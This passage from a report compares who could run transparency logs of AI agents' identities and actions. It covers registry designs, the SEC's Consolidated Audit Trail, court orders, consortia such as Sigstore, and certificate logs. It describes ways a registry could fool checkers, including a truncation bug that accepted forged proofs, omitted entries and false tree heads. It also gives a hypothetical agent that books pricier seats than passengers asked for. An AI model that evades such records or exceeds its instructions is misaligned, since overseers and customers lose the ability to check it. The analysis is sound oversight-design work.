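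| Consistent-unwitnessed | Every proof is valid under a registry key the bank already had, but the bank must take the registry's word for the dates. |
| Unanchored | The proofs fit together, but every key came from the dossier itself, so a forger could have made all of it. |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key did not match the one the bank had, or the evidence from a witness contradicts the registry. |

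The first version of *The Agent Record* had only three verdicts, and "unanchored" was not one of them. The project revised it after two outside reviewers each found, within a day, a different case in which its checking software verified a signature using a key taken from the file it was testing. A forger could have created a key, signed an invented history with it and sent the two together.

The project's own audit then found another serious bug. To check a proof, the software repeatedly halves the size of the tree, and it used an operation that keeps only the last 32 bits of a number. It therefore cut a tree size of 2³² + 1, about 4.3 billion, down to 1 and then halved that to 0. The check stopped early and accepted a forged proof. A dishonest registry could have exploited this without having billions of entries, by signing a tree head that listed a false size.

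The project fixed these bugs and published test cases for them. But when it issued the revised draft in August 2026, no outsider had yet built a working checker from the text alone, and the project wants two outsiders to do so before it considers the specification ready. It reports that a live registry serves a "self-governing community" of more than 600 AI agents, and it credits those agents with helping to work out parts of the design in public debate. Even if that figure is right, probably no one has had much reason to corrupt a registry that small.

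The design handles omission better than AGTP-LOG. The registry should return a signed receipt when it accepts an entry, and an agent can publish that receipt if the entry never appears. A registry could still refuse an entry and issue no receipt. The 1F916 Protocol Project writes that refusal "cannot be prevented, only made evident", but without a receipt the agent may be unable to prove that the registry refused.

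### What a platform could gain from its log

The companies promoting these registries often have something to sell. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that domain companies have a commercial interest in shaping how agents are identified. Sine (2026), who argues for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it benefits if every agent needs one. That interest is not capture, and it may even motivate GoDaddy to run its log well. Capture is a harder problem when a platform could profit at the expense of those who rely on its log.

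Agent owners pay the platform, but the log is supposed to protect whoever deals with their agents. Suppose passengers complain that a travel firm's agent keeps booking more expensive seats than they asked for. If the firm is a large customer, the platform may not want to publicly revoke its agent. It could instead retire the agent under the neutral label "deprecated" and give the same software a new identity. Both entries would be accurate, but a bank checking the log would see a new agent with a clean record.

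AGTP-LOG and ANS do not require entries for complaints, so their logs would not show the problem. The Agent Record allows other agents to log signed claims about an agent, but some people with complaints will not have an agent in the registry.

A platform can also favour its own agents without altering the log. GoDaddy's registry has a search page and a homepage with featured agents, and the log does not record why one agent appears above another. ANS addresses this by publishing its events as a feed, so that rival search services can build their own listings. GoDaddy offers such a feed, but the feed helps only if someone builds a good alternative and people use it.

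A regulator would find it even harder to tell from the public logs whether a platform was turning away competitors. An ANS registration enters the log only when the authority activates the agent, so an application that the authority rejects or leaves pending never appears. An AGTP-LOG platform records rejected entries only in its private operational logs. Removing an agent is more visible under ANS, because the authority has to log the decision.

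Once there are several ANS authorities, a company that one refuses could go to another. For now, the developer software that Courtney and colleagues describe is set up to trust the first authority's certificates. They expect a shared registry to distribute the certificates of all approved authorities later. Whoever controls the list of approved authorities will have much the same power over agent registries that browser makers have over certificate logs.

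Platforms could also learn a lot from lookups. Under AGTP-LOG, anyone checking an agent must contact the platform's log for the latest tree head, and can use a stored proof only if the log is unreachable. The platform can therefore see, for example, which bank is about to deal with which customer's agent. ANS lets an agent carry its receipt so that the bank need not contact the log, but this is optional. If the agent doesn't carry its receipt, the bank has to fetch the record from the log. The bank doesn't need an account to do this, but the operator can see its network address.

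Courtney and colleagues call query privacy "out of scope" for the registration authority. Neither draft restricts what an operator may do with the lookups it sees, including selling them.

An agent's history could also make it harder for a firm to leave a platform. A bank will probably trust an agent with a clean three-year record more than a new one. Under AGTP-LOG, that record is tied to an ID derived from a document the platform issued. If the travel firm moves to another platform, its agent gets a new ID and starts again with no history, because Hood leaves recognition between platforms to a later version.

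Under ANS, reputation can follow the domain, so a firm that owns its domain can keep its history when it changes hosts, but a small business whose agent uses an address under the platform's domain cannot. The Agent Record is the most portable of the three because the agent can take its dossier with it, along with its key if it holds its own. But the old registry has to sign each new dossier, and the project describes no way for another registry to continue the log.

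Market pressure may discourage a platform from abusing these powers. If it shelters dishonest agents, banks and shops can stop accepting any agent it hosts, and its honest customers will have a reason to leave. That threat works well against a small platform but is much weaker against one that hosts half of the agents a shop deals with, because the shop would lose too much trade by refusing them, and customers who left might have to rebuild years of reputation elsewhere.

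## Governments running the log

A legislature can require every developer and platform to submit entries, even a platform that a shop may be unable to turn away because it hosts half of the agents the shop deals with. It can require entries about internal tests, which a developer would have good reason to leave out, and fine those that don't comply. It can also pay for the log out of taxes, so the log would need no sponsor with a stake in its contents. Public bodies have run transparency logs before. For example, Izenpe, a Basque public company, operated one for website certificates.

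A government's power to compel reporting is most useful when it applies to both sides of a deal. For example, the law could require the travel firm's platform to report that an agent bought a seat to Lisbon, and require the airline to report that it sold one. If the platform leaves out the purchase, the airline's report has no match, and an official can ask why. No charity or standards body could make both companies report. For actions that only one company sees, the state would have to rely on inspections and the threat of fines.

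US regulators already use this method for the stock market, and their experience is probably the best evidence of how a compulsory log of agent actions would turn out.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders and trades in US stocks and options. It is not a transparency log, because only regulators can read it and outsiders get no proof that its contents are complete or unchanged. But like a log of AI agent activity, it records actions rather than identities or hashes, and it covers a whole market.

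The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required the consolidated audit trail. Regulators used to piece together trading across markets from several incomplete sources, a slow and error-prone process, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which directed the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, to build a single system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024.

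A FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT runs the database for the exchanges. If a broker passes an investor's order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange, all three report what they did with it. FINRA CAT matches the reports in what the plan calls a "daisy chain" and gives the sequence one number, so that regulators can follow the order from its origin to its execution or cancellation. If a firm in the middle fails to report, there should be a break in the chain. Each customer has a separate identifier that links their trades across brokers.

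Supporters can point to cases that CAT data helped build. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that defends the CAT, cites the SEC's 2022 charges over an alleged $47 million scheme. A trader named Williams allegedly traded shortly before or during large orders by his associate's employer, then closed his positions once the price had moved. SEC staff used the CAT to uncover the trades. Finding this pattern requires comparing one firm's orders with another person's trades, and no developer or platform could do that for agents across the whole market.

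The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some storage and processing rules, the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. At the 2024 volume, that is roughly a dollar per million events, which suggests that the cost per entry would not rule out a state log of agent actions. A government planning one would still have to estimate how many actions agents will take, and the SEC's estimate for a much older industry was too low by a factor of ten.

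The argument over who should pay has been just as damaging. The CAT has struggled to settle its funding for three years at a time, although a state can in principle fund a log for decades. Under the current model, the exchanges and FINRA together pay a third of the cost, and buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers pay a third each. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version in July 2025, and the exchanges kept the CAT running on reserves. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026, which opponents promptly challenged in court. The replacement bars the operators from billing brokers after March 2028.

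On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the agency would rescind Rule 613, have exchanges and brokers report directly to it or to a body it designates, and fund the system with money from Congress. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations would give up control, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing arrangement remains in place for now.

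Much of the securities industry wants Congress to pay for the CAT, including FINRA, Nasdaq, the trading firm Citadel, and SIFMA, the industry's trade association. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". Supporters argue that the SEC has been free to ask for features that others pay for, and would ask for fewer if it had to defend the bill before Congress. They may well be right about costs, but the change would also leave a single agency writing the reporting rules, holding the data, and using it to bring cases against people.

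### The fight over personal data

The original plan called for collecting investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete the personal details they already held. A regulator who wants to know which investor made a trade now has to ask the broker.

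The customer identifier remains, however, and SEC Commissioner Peirce thinks the remaining data is still too dangerous. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, she calls the CAT a repository of every order and trade by every investor in the US markets. She worries that an official with access could get past the remaining safeguards to "stalk personal or political enemies". Most would never do so, she writes, but "restraints on government power have to contemplate the few who might". She objects more fundamentally to monitoring people who aren't suspected of anything, especially when the government that collects the data also decides what counts as wrongdoing.

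Since 2024, the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA) has led a lawsuit to shut down the CAT. The NCLA argues that the system seizes private financial data without due process, violating the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and forces people to reveal their associations, violating the First. By July 2026, the SEC had twice persuaded the court to suspend the case for six months and was asking for a third pause, so the claims had gone two years without a ruling.

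Theft is another risk. The American Securities Association, which has led the industry's opposition, calls the CAT a "honeypot" for hostile states. In July 2026 it seized on an inspector general's investigation into leaked SEC case files (Randall, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, 2026). The leak involved case files, not the CAT, but it weakened the argument for trusting the agency with more data.

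### A record of agents as a record of people

The CAT shows what someone bought on the stock market. A log of agent actions could show that a customer's agent looked up divorce lawyers on Monday, moved money to a new account on Tuesday and wrote to a landlord on Wednesday. Removing the customer's name would help only a little, because a few weeks of entries would still identify many people. Linking one person's entries makes the log useful to investigators, but it also creates a file on that person.

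Publishing the log would make this worse. Peirce's imagined official has to get past some procedures to misuse the CAT, but police would not need a warrant to read a public log. If the actions themselves were public, a legal limit on official access would protect almost nobody.

An obvious safeguard for a closed log is to require a warrant to search it, but US law is unsettled on whether the government would need one. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a third party such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that rule to a week of phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A detailed history of what someone's agent did seems closer to those location records than to a bank statement, though a government lawyer would surely argue the opposite. A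 statute could settle the matter by requiring a judge's approval for each search.

Another reply is to give the log to an independent agency and forbid it to share what it holds. That protection lasts only as long as the law stays in force. The US Census Bureau promised confidentiality to the people who answered the 1940 census. Congress lifted the protection in 1942 as a war measure, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C.

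Hash-only submission is the best of the three replies, even if hashes hide less than they seem to, because a government cannot repurpose content it never receives. Companies would keep the original records, and an investigator with a warrant could demand a particular one. After its retreat on personal data, the CAT is partway to this design, with trades in one place and names in another. That change took years of lawsuits and complaints, but a new log could be built this way from the start.

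### Orders that reach private operators

A government can still intervene in a log that a private company runs. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it later sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the chats of ordinary ChatGPT users around the world, though OpenAI said it did not cover those of Enterprise and Edu customers.

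Those users had no part in the lawsuit. One of them tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused because, in her view, the order only made a company keep evidence for a case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved. In January 2026, Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

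Wang was right that storing a record for a court is different from watching people. But in this case a newspaper's copyright claim, with no intelligence agency involved, was enough to override a company's promise about deletion. A log of agent actions would attract many more legal claims, because agents sign contracts and spend money, and people sue over both. Even a log of hashes could make court orders more effective, because it would give a plaintiff a numbered list of records to demand from whoever holds the originals and would reveal whether a company had quietly deleted one.

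Courts have been less clear about whether they can make an operator deceive its readers. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided the question. An order to sign a false tree head for one chosen reader would raise a similar issue, and it might also ban the operator from disclosing the order. US law already allows such bans for some demands for customer records, although the recipient can challenge them.

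A private operator can challenge a demand for data in court, as OpenAI and Apple both did. When the state runs the log, one official can ask another for the data, and nobody with a reason to refuse may ever hear about the request. This is a good reason to keep the log outside government, but it depends on the operator having the money and the will to fight, and a small firm might simply comply.

### One agent, three countries

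Suppose a customer in Brazil asks an agent running on American servers to book a flight with a Portuguese airline. Each of the three countries could claim that the booking belongs in its own log. The American log might list the agent as suspended because its owner is under sanctions, while a European log lists it in good standing. Both logs can pass every cryptographic check, and those checks can't determine which listing is right.

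An airline would probably follow whichever log its own regulator enforces. An agent that works worldwide would then need an entry in dozens of national logs, and its status would change from one shop to the next.

Governments have good reasons not to rely on each other's logs. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a European bank would be rash to treat a Chinese state log as neutral. Officials in Beijing could object to an American log on similar grounds. Their data laws also conflict. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not recognise a foreign court's order to transfer personal data unless the order is based on an international agreement. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign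 courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. An operator that held entries from all three places could have to break one government's law to obey another's.

Still, states accept each other's records when the claim is narrow enough. Each country signs the data in its electronic passports with its own key, and border officers elsewhere check the signature. The issuing country vouches only for its own document, and the country at the border can still refuse entry. Logs of agent identities could probably work the same way, with Brazil vouching for agents that Brazilian firms own and Portugal deciding whether to let them trade. Action logs are a much harder case because, if a Brazilian customer and a Portuguese airline disagree about what an agent agreed to, each government would be asking the other to accept its version of the facts.

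Rivalry between states might be useful. Governments could act as witnesses for each other's logs, and a hostile government has a strong motive to expose a rival that alters past entries.

### What governments have asked for

No government appears to have proposed running a public log of agents' actions itself. Governments have instead asked companies to identify their agents and systems and to keep their own records.

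In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. In the paper, the centre asks how to log an agent's actions so that nobody can tamper with the record, but it is referring to records that each organisation keeps for its own systems.

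The EU's AI Act likewise leaves event logs with the companies that supply and use high-risk systems. It also provides for a public database, which the European Commission would run, where suppliers register those systems. China requires companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms and generative AI services, and its internet regulator publishes lists of the ones it has registered. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also requires network operators to keep their own logs for at least six months. The European and Chinese registers resemble identity records, and both are ordinary databases that an official can edit without leaving a public trace.

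This restraint is understandable, because a government that can demand a company's records already gets most of what a log would give it, without paying for one or letting the public check its work. If a state did decide to collect records of agents' actions, it would more likely build something like the CAT, with compulsory reporting and no public access, than a log that citizens could audit. The argument for a state operator is that it can compel reporting, but this power does not oblige it to publish what it collects.

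### Agents the state would rather hide

Governments will use agents too, and they will not want all of them in the log. In the EU's database, police, migration and border authorities register many of their high-risk AI systems in a section that the public cannot see, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American aviation has a similar exception. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their identity and position, which hobbyists collect and publish, but since 2019 government aircraft on sensitive missions have been able to get permission to switch the signal off.

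Exempting police AI agents from the log would not be enough for undercover work. Suppose a police force sends an agent to buy stolen card numbers from a criminal marketplace that deals only with agents in the log. The police would need the operator to list their agent under a false owner, much as they give an undercover officer false papers. The log's proofs would not show that the owner was false. A private operator might receive the same request, but a state operator would have less reason to resist it. Once a procedure for making false entries existed, it would probably spread beyond the police.

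A government might also omit entries to hide its own mistakes. If a welfare office's agent wrongly cut off thousands of payments, the ministry responsible would have the same motive to leave out the entries as a company with an embarrassing incident, and it might share a budget or a boss with the log's operator. It would help to put the log under a separate agency and to give the people who lost their payments a receipt they could check against the log.

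For undercover work, a law could require a judge to approve each false entry and require the operator to log a commitment to the true one, which would be disclosed after a fixed number of years. The United States treats wiretaps somewhat similarly, in that a judge has to authorise them and the courts publish a count every year. Readers of the log would know how many entries were false, but not which ones. Police forces could probably accept that. Intelligence and military agencies might refuse to let anyone publish even the number, and an operator that answers to the same government would find it hard to overrule them.

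## Standards consortia and open-source foundations

Supporters of a consortium want the operator to answer to many organisations, some of them competitors, so that no single government or large customer can pressure it.

People who want "the industry" to run an agent log may mean any of three jobs. The first is writing the format, which specifies what an entry contains and how readers check it. The second is approving operators by deciding which logs other people's software will accept, which includes the power to shut a log out altogether. The third is running the servers and holding the signing key. The operator who does this can leave out entries or show different readers different versions of the log.

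Existing bodies divide these jobs very differently. The table includes the CA/Browser Forum, where companies that issue website certificates agree on rules with browser makers, and Sigstore, a free service for signing software.

| Body | Format | Approval | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Writes it | No role | No role |
| CA/Browser Forum | Writes rules for certificate authorities | Leaves it to each browser maker | No role |
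| Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service project | Hosts the specifications | Nobody does this yet | GoDaddy runs its own |
| Sigstore | Writes it | Sends users' software a signed list of accepted logs | Runs the public log |

The case for a consortium is strongest when it comes to running the log's servers. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Microsoft jointly ran a log of hashes of their agents' actions. If OpenAI wanted to remove an entry, it would need the cooperation of engineers who work for its rivals and would probably be willing to tell the press. A company running its own log would have to persuade only its own staff. The members would also share the cost, and none of them could change the admission rules alone. But the other members could check only the entries that a company submits.

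### Sigstore: rivals sharing one log

Google and Red Hat started Sigstore, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a membership body within the Linux Foundation, now runs its public service. When a developer signs a program, Sigstore typically confirms their identity through a login with a company such as Google or GitHub. It then issues a certificate that expires within minutes and records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor. Each entry records a single signing and contains a hash of the program, not the program itself.

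According to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the log handled 14 to 15 million unique identities a month by September 2025, up from 5 to 6 million in January. NVIDIA uses Sigstore to sign AI models.

Engineers from Google, Chainguard, GitHub, Red Hat and Stacklok keep Rekor running on a round-the-clock rota, according to Cloud Native Now's *SigstoreCon Supply Chain Day 2024*. Anderson's *Running Sigstore as a Managed Service* (2023) reports that they keep the service's settings in a shared repository and review changes before making them. If someone changes the main server settings any other way, software immediately restores the old ones.

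Sigstore is one operator, although it has staff from several employers on duty. A Google engineer who wanted to drop entries would therefore have to do it where colleagues from other firms could see. Outsiders can't see the repository, which the team keeps private to protect operational details. In 2023 the service also ran on Google Cloud, including the systems that manage its keys, so Google could in principle have interfered without touching the repository.

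Sigstore aims for its log to be available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. It reported meeting that target throughout 2024. Courtney and colleagues want the registration authority in ANS to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours. If an agent log went down for 44 hours, new agents might be unable to register. Sigstore doesn't compensate users when it misses its target, and the target covers only whether the service responds, not whether the log is complete or everyone sees the same version.

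OpenSSF also funds some of the monitoring of Rekor. It funded Trail of Bits' upgrade of the monitoring software, and Sigstore (2026) reports that OpenSSF is paying for a public monitoring website. This work is useful, but it means the log and some of its monitors depend on the same budget.

### Rekor's second version

Sigstore released a redesigned version of its log, Rekor, in October 2025. The original version answers readers' requests from a live database. The new one publishes its hash tree as tiles, which are fixed files that ordinary web caches can store and serve. A reader's software downloads the few tiles it needs and works out the proof itself. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, this cuts storage and server costs and lets the log take more entries per second.

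Rekor v2 also waits a few seconds until a signature is in the tree and then returns the inclusion proof. That would be quick enough even for an agent that exists for five minutes, so an agent log built this way might not need to rely on promises of inclusion. Sigstore moved some other work out of the log, including timestamping, which now has its own service, and the team plans another service for searching.

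The redesign was also supposed to add witnesses. Sigstore's announcement of the test version, *Rekor v2*, listed witnessing as "to be implemented", and at the October release Sigstore said it would come "soon". OpenSSF's annual report then set goals for 2026 that included joining a public witness network and finding a wider range of log operators.

Early in 2026, Sigstore expected to make Rekor v2 the default within months. It now plans to keep the old log as the default "for the foreseeable future". The new version breaks some older software, and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will break it again, so the team wants to avoid disrupting users twice. Projects can still choose v2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that uses it by default.

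The decision is sensible for users, but it may slow the plan to add operators, because Sigstore had said it would look for them once running a log became cheaper. The settings it published with v2 list the same operator for both versions.

Extra operators would help only if users' software counted them correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in one of Sigstore's software libraries. A user could require proof from several logs, but the library counted entries instead of operators, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Sigstore has fixed the flaw.

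### The CA/Browser Forum as a model

If many companies ran agent registries, someone would have to decide which ones to trust. Courtney and colleagues hope for a standards body "analogous to the CA/Browser Forum", an informal association formed in 2005.

The Forum's voting members are either certificate issuers, which have to pass regular outside audits, or certificate consumers, which make software, such as browsers, that relies on certificates. Others can take part in discussions without voting. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote, whatever their size. A ballot passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by consumers, so either group can block the other.

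In practice, browser makers have more power than certificate issuers. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a website certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. Every browser maker that voted supported it, but most issuers opposed it and the ballot failed. A few months later Apple announced that its devices would reject new certificates with longer lives anyway, and the issuers had to comply. When Apple proposed a limit of 47 days in 2025, nobody voted against it.

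The Forum cannot punish its members, and it doesn't approve certificate logs. Its rules work because a browser maker can refuse an issuer's certificates, which forces most of that issuer's customers to leave. An agent forum would need members with similar power, who relied on the registries and could turn agents away without much harm to themselves. Banks and payment networks might qualify. Large technology companies are less suitable because many of them also host agents. The web has a milder version of this problem, since Google both makes a browser and issues certificates.

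ANS's backers so far are mostly technology suppliers. In the June announcement of the project, the Linux Foundation quoted executives from Cloudflare, Cisco, Salesforce and the network company Infoblox, among others, but nobody from a bank, a shop or a consumer group. One supporter, Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, said the foundation's governance would ensure that "no single actor can compromise the integrity of agent discovery". That governance can probably stop one company from rewriting the specification, but the announcement contains nothing about who would run or approve the logs.

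GoDaddy (2026) was only partly right when it told a domain-industry meeting that ANS is already "subject to existing governance", naming the Forum as one of the bodies involved. ANS gives each agent an ordinary website certificate, which the Forum's rules cover, and a second certificate naming the agent and its version. The rules prohibit public certificate authorities from issuing the second, so a private authority does. The Forum therefore has no say over the second certificate or the log. Courtney and colleagues leave fees, disputes and control of the root certificates to a future paper on governance.

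The Linux Foundation hosts other agent projects, including the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents and DNS-AID, a standard for finding them. These projects also write formats, and none appears to have taken steps towards running or approving a log.

### The IETF's unfinished work

The IETF has no membership fees or formal votes. People take part as individuals, and a working group's chairs judge whether there is rough consensus. These rules make it harder to buy influence directly, although employers still pay for most of the time participants spend on drafts.

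Its most relevant proposal for recording agents' actions comes from an Ericsson engineer and a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer SIT. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell whose agent was at fault.

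In this design, a recorder notes each action and signs the record, and an audit store keeps the full version. A transparency log, which may hold only a hash of the content, issues a receipt showing that the record existed in that form. Each company records its own part under a shared tracking number. An auditor can later use that number to gather the records and receipts and check whether the agents did what the user had authorised.

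One company may hold several of these roles. For example, the agent's host could also be the recorder. To reduce the risk of collusion, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose either using an independent recorder or registering the records in a log. The log is the weaker safeguard because it cannot expose a record that was false from the start.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also say that anyone worried about a compromised operator should register the same records in several logs and check that they agree. Their design offers no protection if the operators in every role collude, or if a service refuses to record what happened at its end. It also leaves open who should run the logs or approve their operators. They call for a later document on which kinds of party may submit records, so even a body that only writes formats would have some influence over who can submit them.

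In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group on the subject. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request, and they expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined it on 6 July without giving a reason in its public history of the request. Overlap with other groups may have counted against it. Kühlewind's request listed six areas of technical overlap, and in a May discussion, the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing work on identity and authorisation.

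The September draft, published two months after the refusal, presents the design as a way to combine existing IETF standards. Its authors don't appear to have asked for another session since.

Other agent proposals have struggled too. In a non-binding show of hands at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, participants in a session on agent communication supported creating a working group but were sceptical of its proposed scope, according to the news site Forkast. The IETF also postponed a decision on a group for agent discovery, where the competing proposals include ANS and DNS-AID. A company that wants to launch an agent log now will probably have to choose its own format, and the first format to attract many users may become the standard before the IETF finishes its work.

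### Capture by the members

OpenSSF is fairly open about selling board seats. A Premier member pays $250,000 to $270,000 and appoints one voting board member. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 as a General member. General members elect one representative per ten members, up to three. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies join free and share one seat.

Fifteen of the 20 board members listed in the annual report represent individual companies, including Google, Apple, Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub each have a representative, as do IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. An agent consortium with the same rules would probably give most of its board seats to companies whose agents it logged, and customers who lost money to those agents would have no seat.

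OpenSSF says that membership never affects project decisions, which belong to each project's maintainers. Sigstore's maintainers come from many companies and several universities, and outsiders can contribute without paying. This offers real protection in day-to-day work, but the board still controls the budget, may meet in private, and appoints three of the nine members of the technical council that oversees the projects. Bob Callaway, who heads Google's open-source security team, is vice chair of that council and also sits on Sigstore's steering committee. A member unhappy with the log could apply pressure without mentioning any specific entry, though none of this shows that anyone has misused Sigstore.

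Members can also shape the format to suit their own products. Individuals ordinarily sign in to Sigstore with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account, which is easiest for people who are already customers of OpenSSF's members. However, Rekor v2 dropped support for several little-used entry types, including rpm, a software package format that Red Hat created. Support for rpm would probably have stayed if the log were run for Red Hat's benefit.

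A cruder form of capture is to pack a membership vote. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued the largest steel firm, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against that firm. The legal remedy took eight years, which would be a long wait for a company whose agents cannot get into a log.

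Consortia may be even slower to discipline their own members than browser makers were to punish Symantec, a major certificate issuer. They succeeded only because they acted on their own authority. After repeated failures at Symantec, Google announced in March 2017 that Chrome would withdraw trust in the company's certificates. It finished in October 2018, 19 months later, even though it didn't need Symantec's dues. A consortium that expels a large member loses that member's fees and perhaps some of its engineers. Its members would also be voting to shut out a competitor, which invites an antitrust claim.

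Competition between members gives little protection against capture when they all want the same thing. Google's engineers might expose OpenAI for deleting an entry, but both companies would benefit from a rule that kept internal tests, like the one behind the July attack, out of the log. The Linux Foundation warns participants to obey antitrust law, but that law mainly protects competition, and a narrow definition of a reportable incident might not break it.

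The best response is to adopt the Forum's two classes of voter and give those who rely on the log a veto over its rules. Banks would probably object to rules that left out incidents that might cost them money. They would have less reason to object when the losses fell on someone else, so consumer groups would also need votes, and probably funding to attend meetings. Drafting rules takes years of meetings, and the companies with agents to protect can afford to send someone to all of them.

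## Independent nonprofits and small operators

Companies that sell agents would hold most of the votes in a consortium. An independent nonprofit sells no agents, so it has little reason to omit entries that embarrass a developer. It also has little use for a record of what people's agents do, because it has no police powers.

In August 2025, Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), closed a service that could have been used to track people's browsing. At the start of that year, browsers were sending it more than four billion requests a day to check whether websites' certificates were still valid. Each request revealed which site someone at a particular network address was visiting. According to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report*, Let's Encrypt never kept this data, but it worried that even a well-meaning authority could make a mistake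 or be ordered to save it. A company that charged banks to look up agents would find it harder to close such a service because it would lose the fees.

Let's Encrypt also runs certificate logs, but it has a stake in them. It issues most of the world's public certificates, so its logs mainly list certificates it issued. Chrome required each certificate to have receipts from two logs, and ISRG's executive director wrote in *Introducing Oak, a Free and Open Certificate Transparency Log* (Aas, 2019) that running one would help the organisation "take control of our destiny". Two much smaller operators, Geomys and IPng Networks, are better examples of independent operators because neither issues certificates.

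### Why Let's Encrypt closed Oak

Let's Encrypt ran its first production log, Oak, on Amazon's cloud. By 2025 the yearly cloud bill for its older logs was "approaching seven figures", Aas (2025) reported in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. He mainly blamed storing the logs in a relational database. Operators split their logs into shards by certificate expiry date, and a six-month shard had grown to 7 to 10 terabytes. One of Let's Encrypt's test logs had failed when it hit a 16-tebibyte limit in the database software.

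Monitors that tried to download a whole log could also overload the database. When operators slowed these downloads, the monitors took longer to find bad certificates. Several important logs had also missed the 24-hour deadline for adding entries, and browsers can drop a log for that.

Oak stopped taking entries in December 2025, and Let's Encrypt scheduled its final shutdown for the end of February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists two replacements, Sycamore and Willow, as the production logs.

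MerkleMap, which runs a commercial certificate monitor, disputes the bill. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that 20 terabytes of Amazon database storage costs $27,600 a year at list price, and that the whole database should cost no more than $200,000. It adds that Amazon's cloud business is one of ISRG's top sponsors and would gain traffic from the new design. Aas published no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much Oak cost. But Geomys gets the savings on its own server, so they don't depend on Amazon.

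### A log made of files

In the older design, a reader sends the hash of a certificate, and the server finds the entry and builds an inclusion proof. Each certificate needs a different answer, so a cache can rarely reuse a stored one. Cloudflare estimated that a server needs a database of 5 to 10 terabytes to answer tens of millions of these requests a day.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who runs Geomys, proposed the static design in 2023. It cuts the Merkle tree into tiles, as Sigstore's Rekor v2 does. A full tile holds 256 neighbouring hashes from one level of the tree, or 256 of the entries themselves. Since 256 is 2⁸, the hashes in one tile are enough to work out eight levels of the tree:

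```
entries in the log:          2^31 (about 2 billion)
levels that one tile covers: 8
tiles for one proof:         31 / 8, rounded up = 4
size of a full hash tile:    256 × 32 bytes = 8 KB
```

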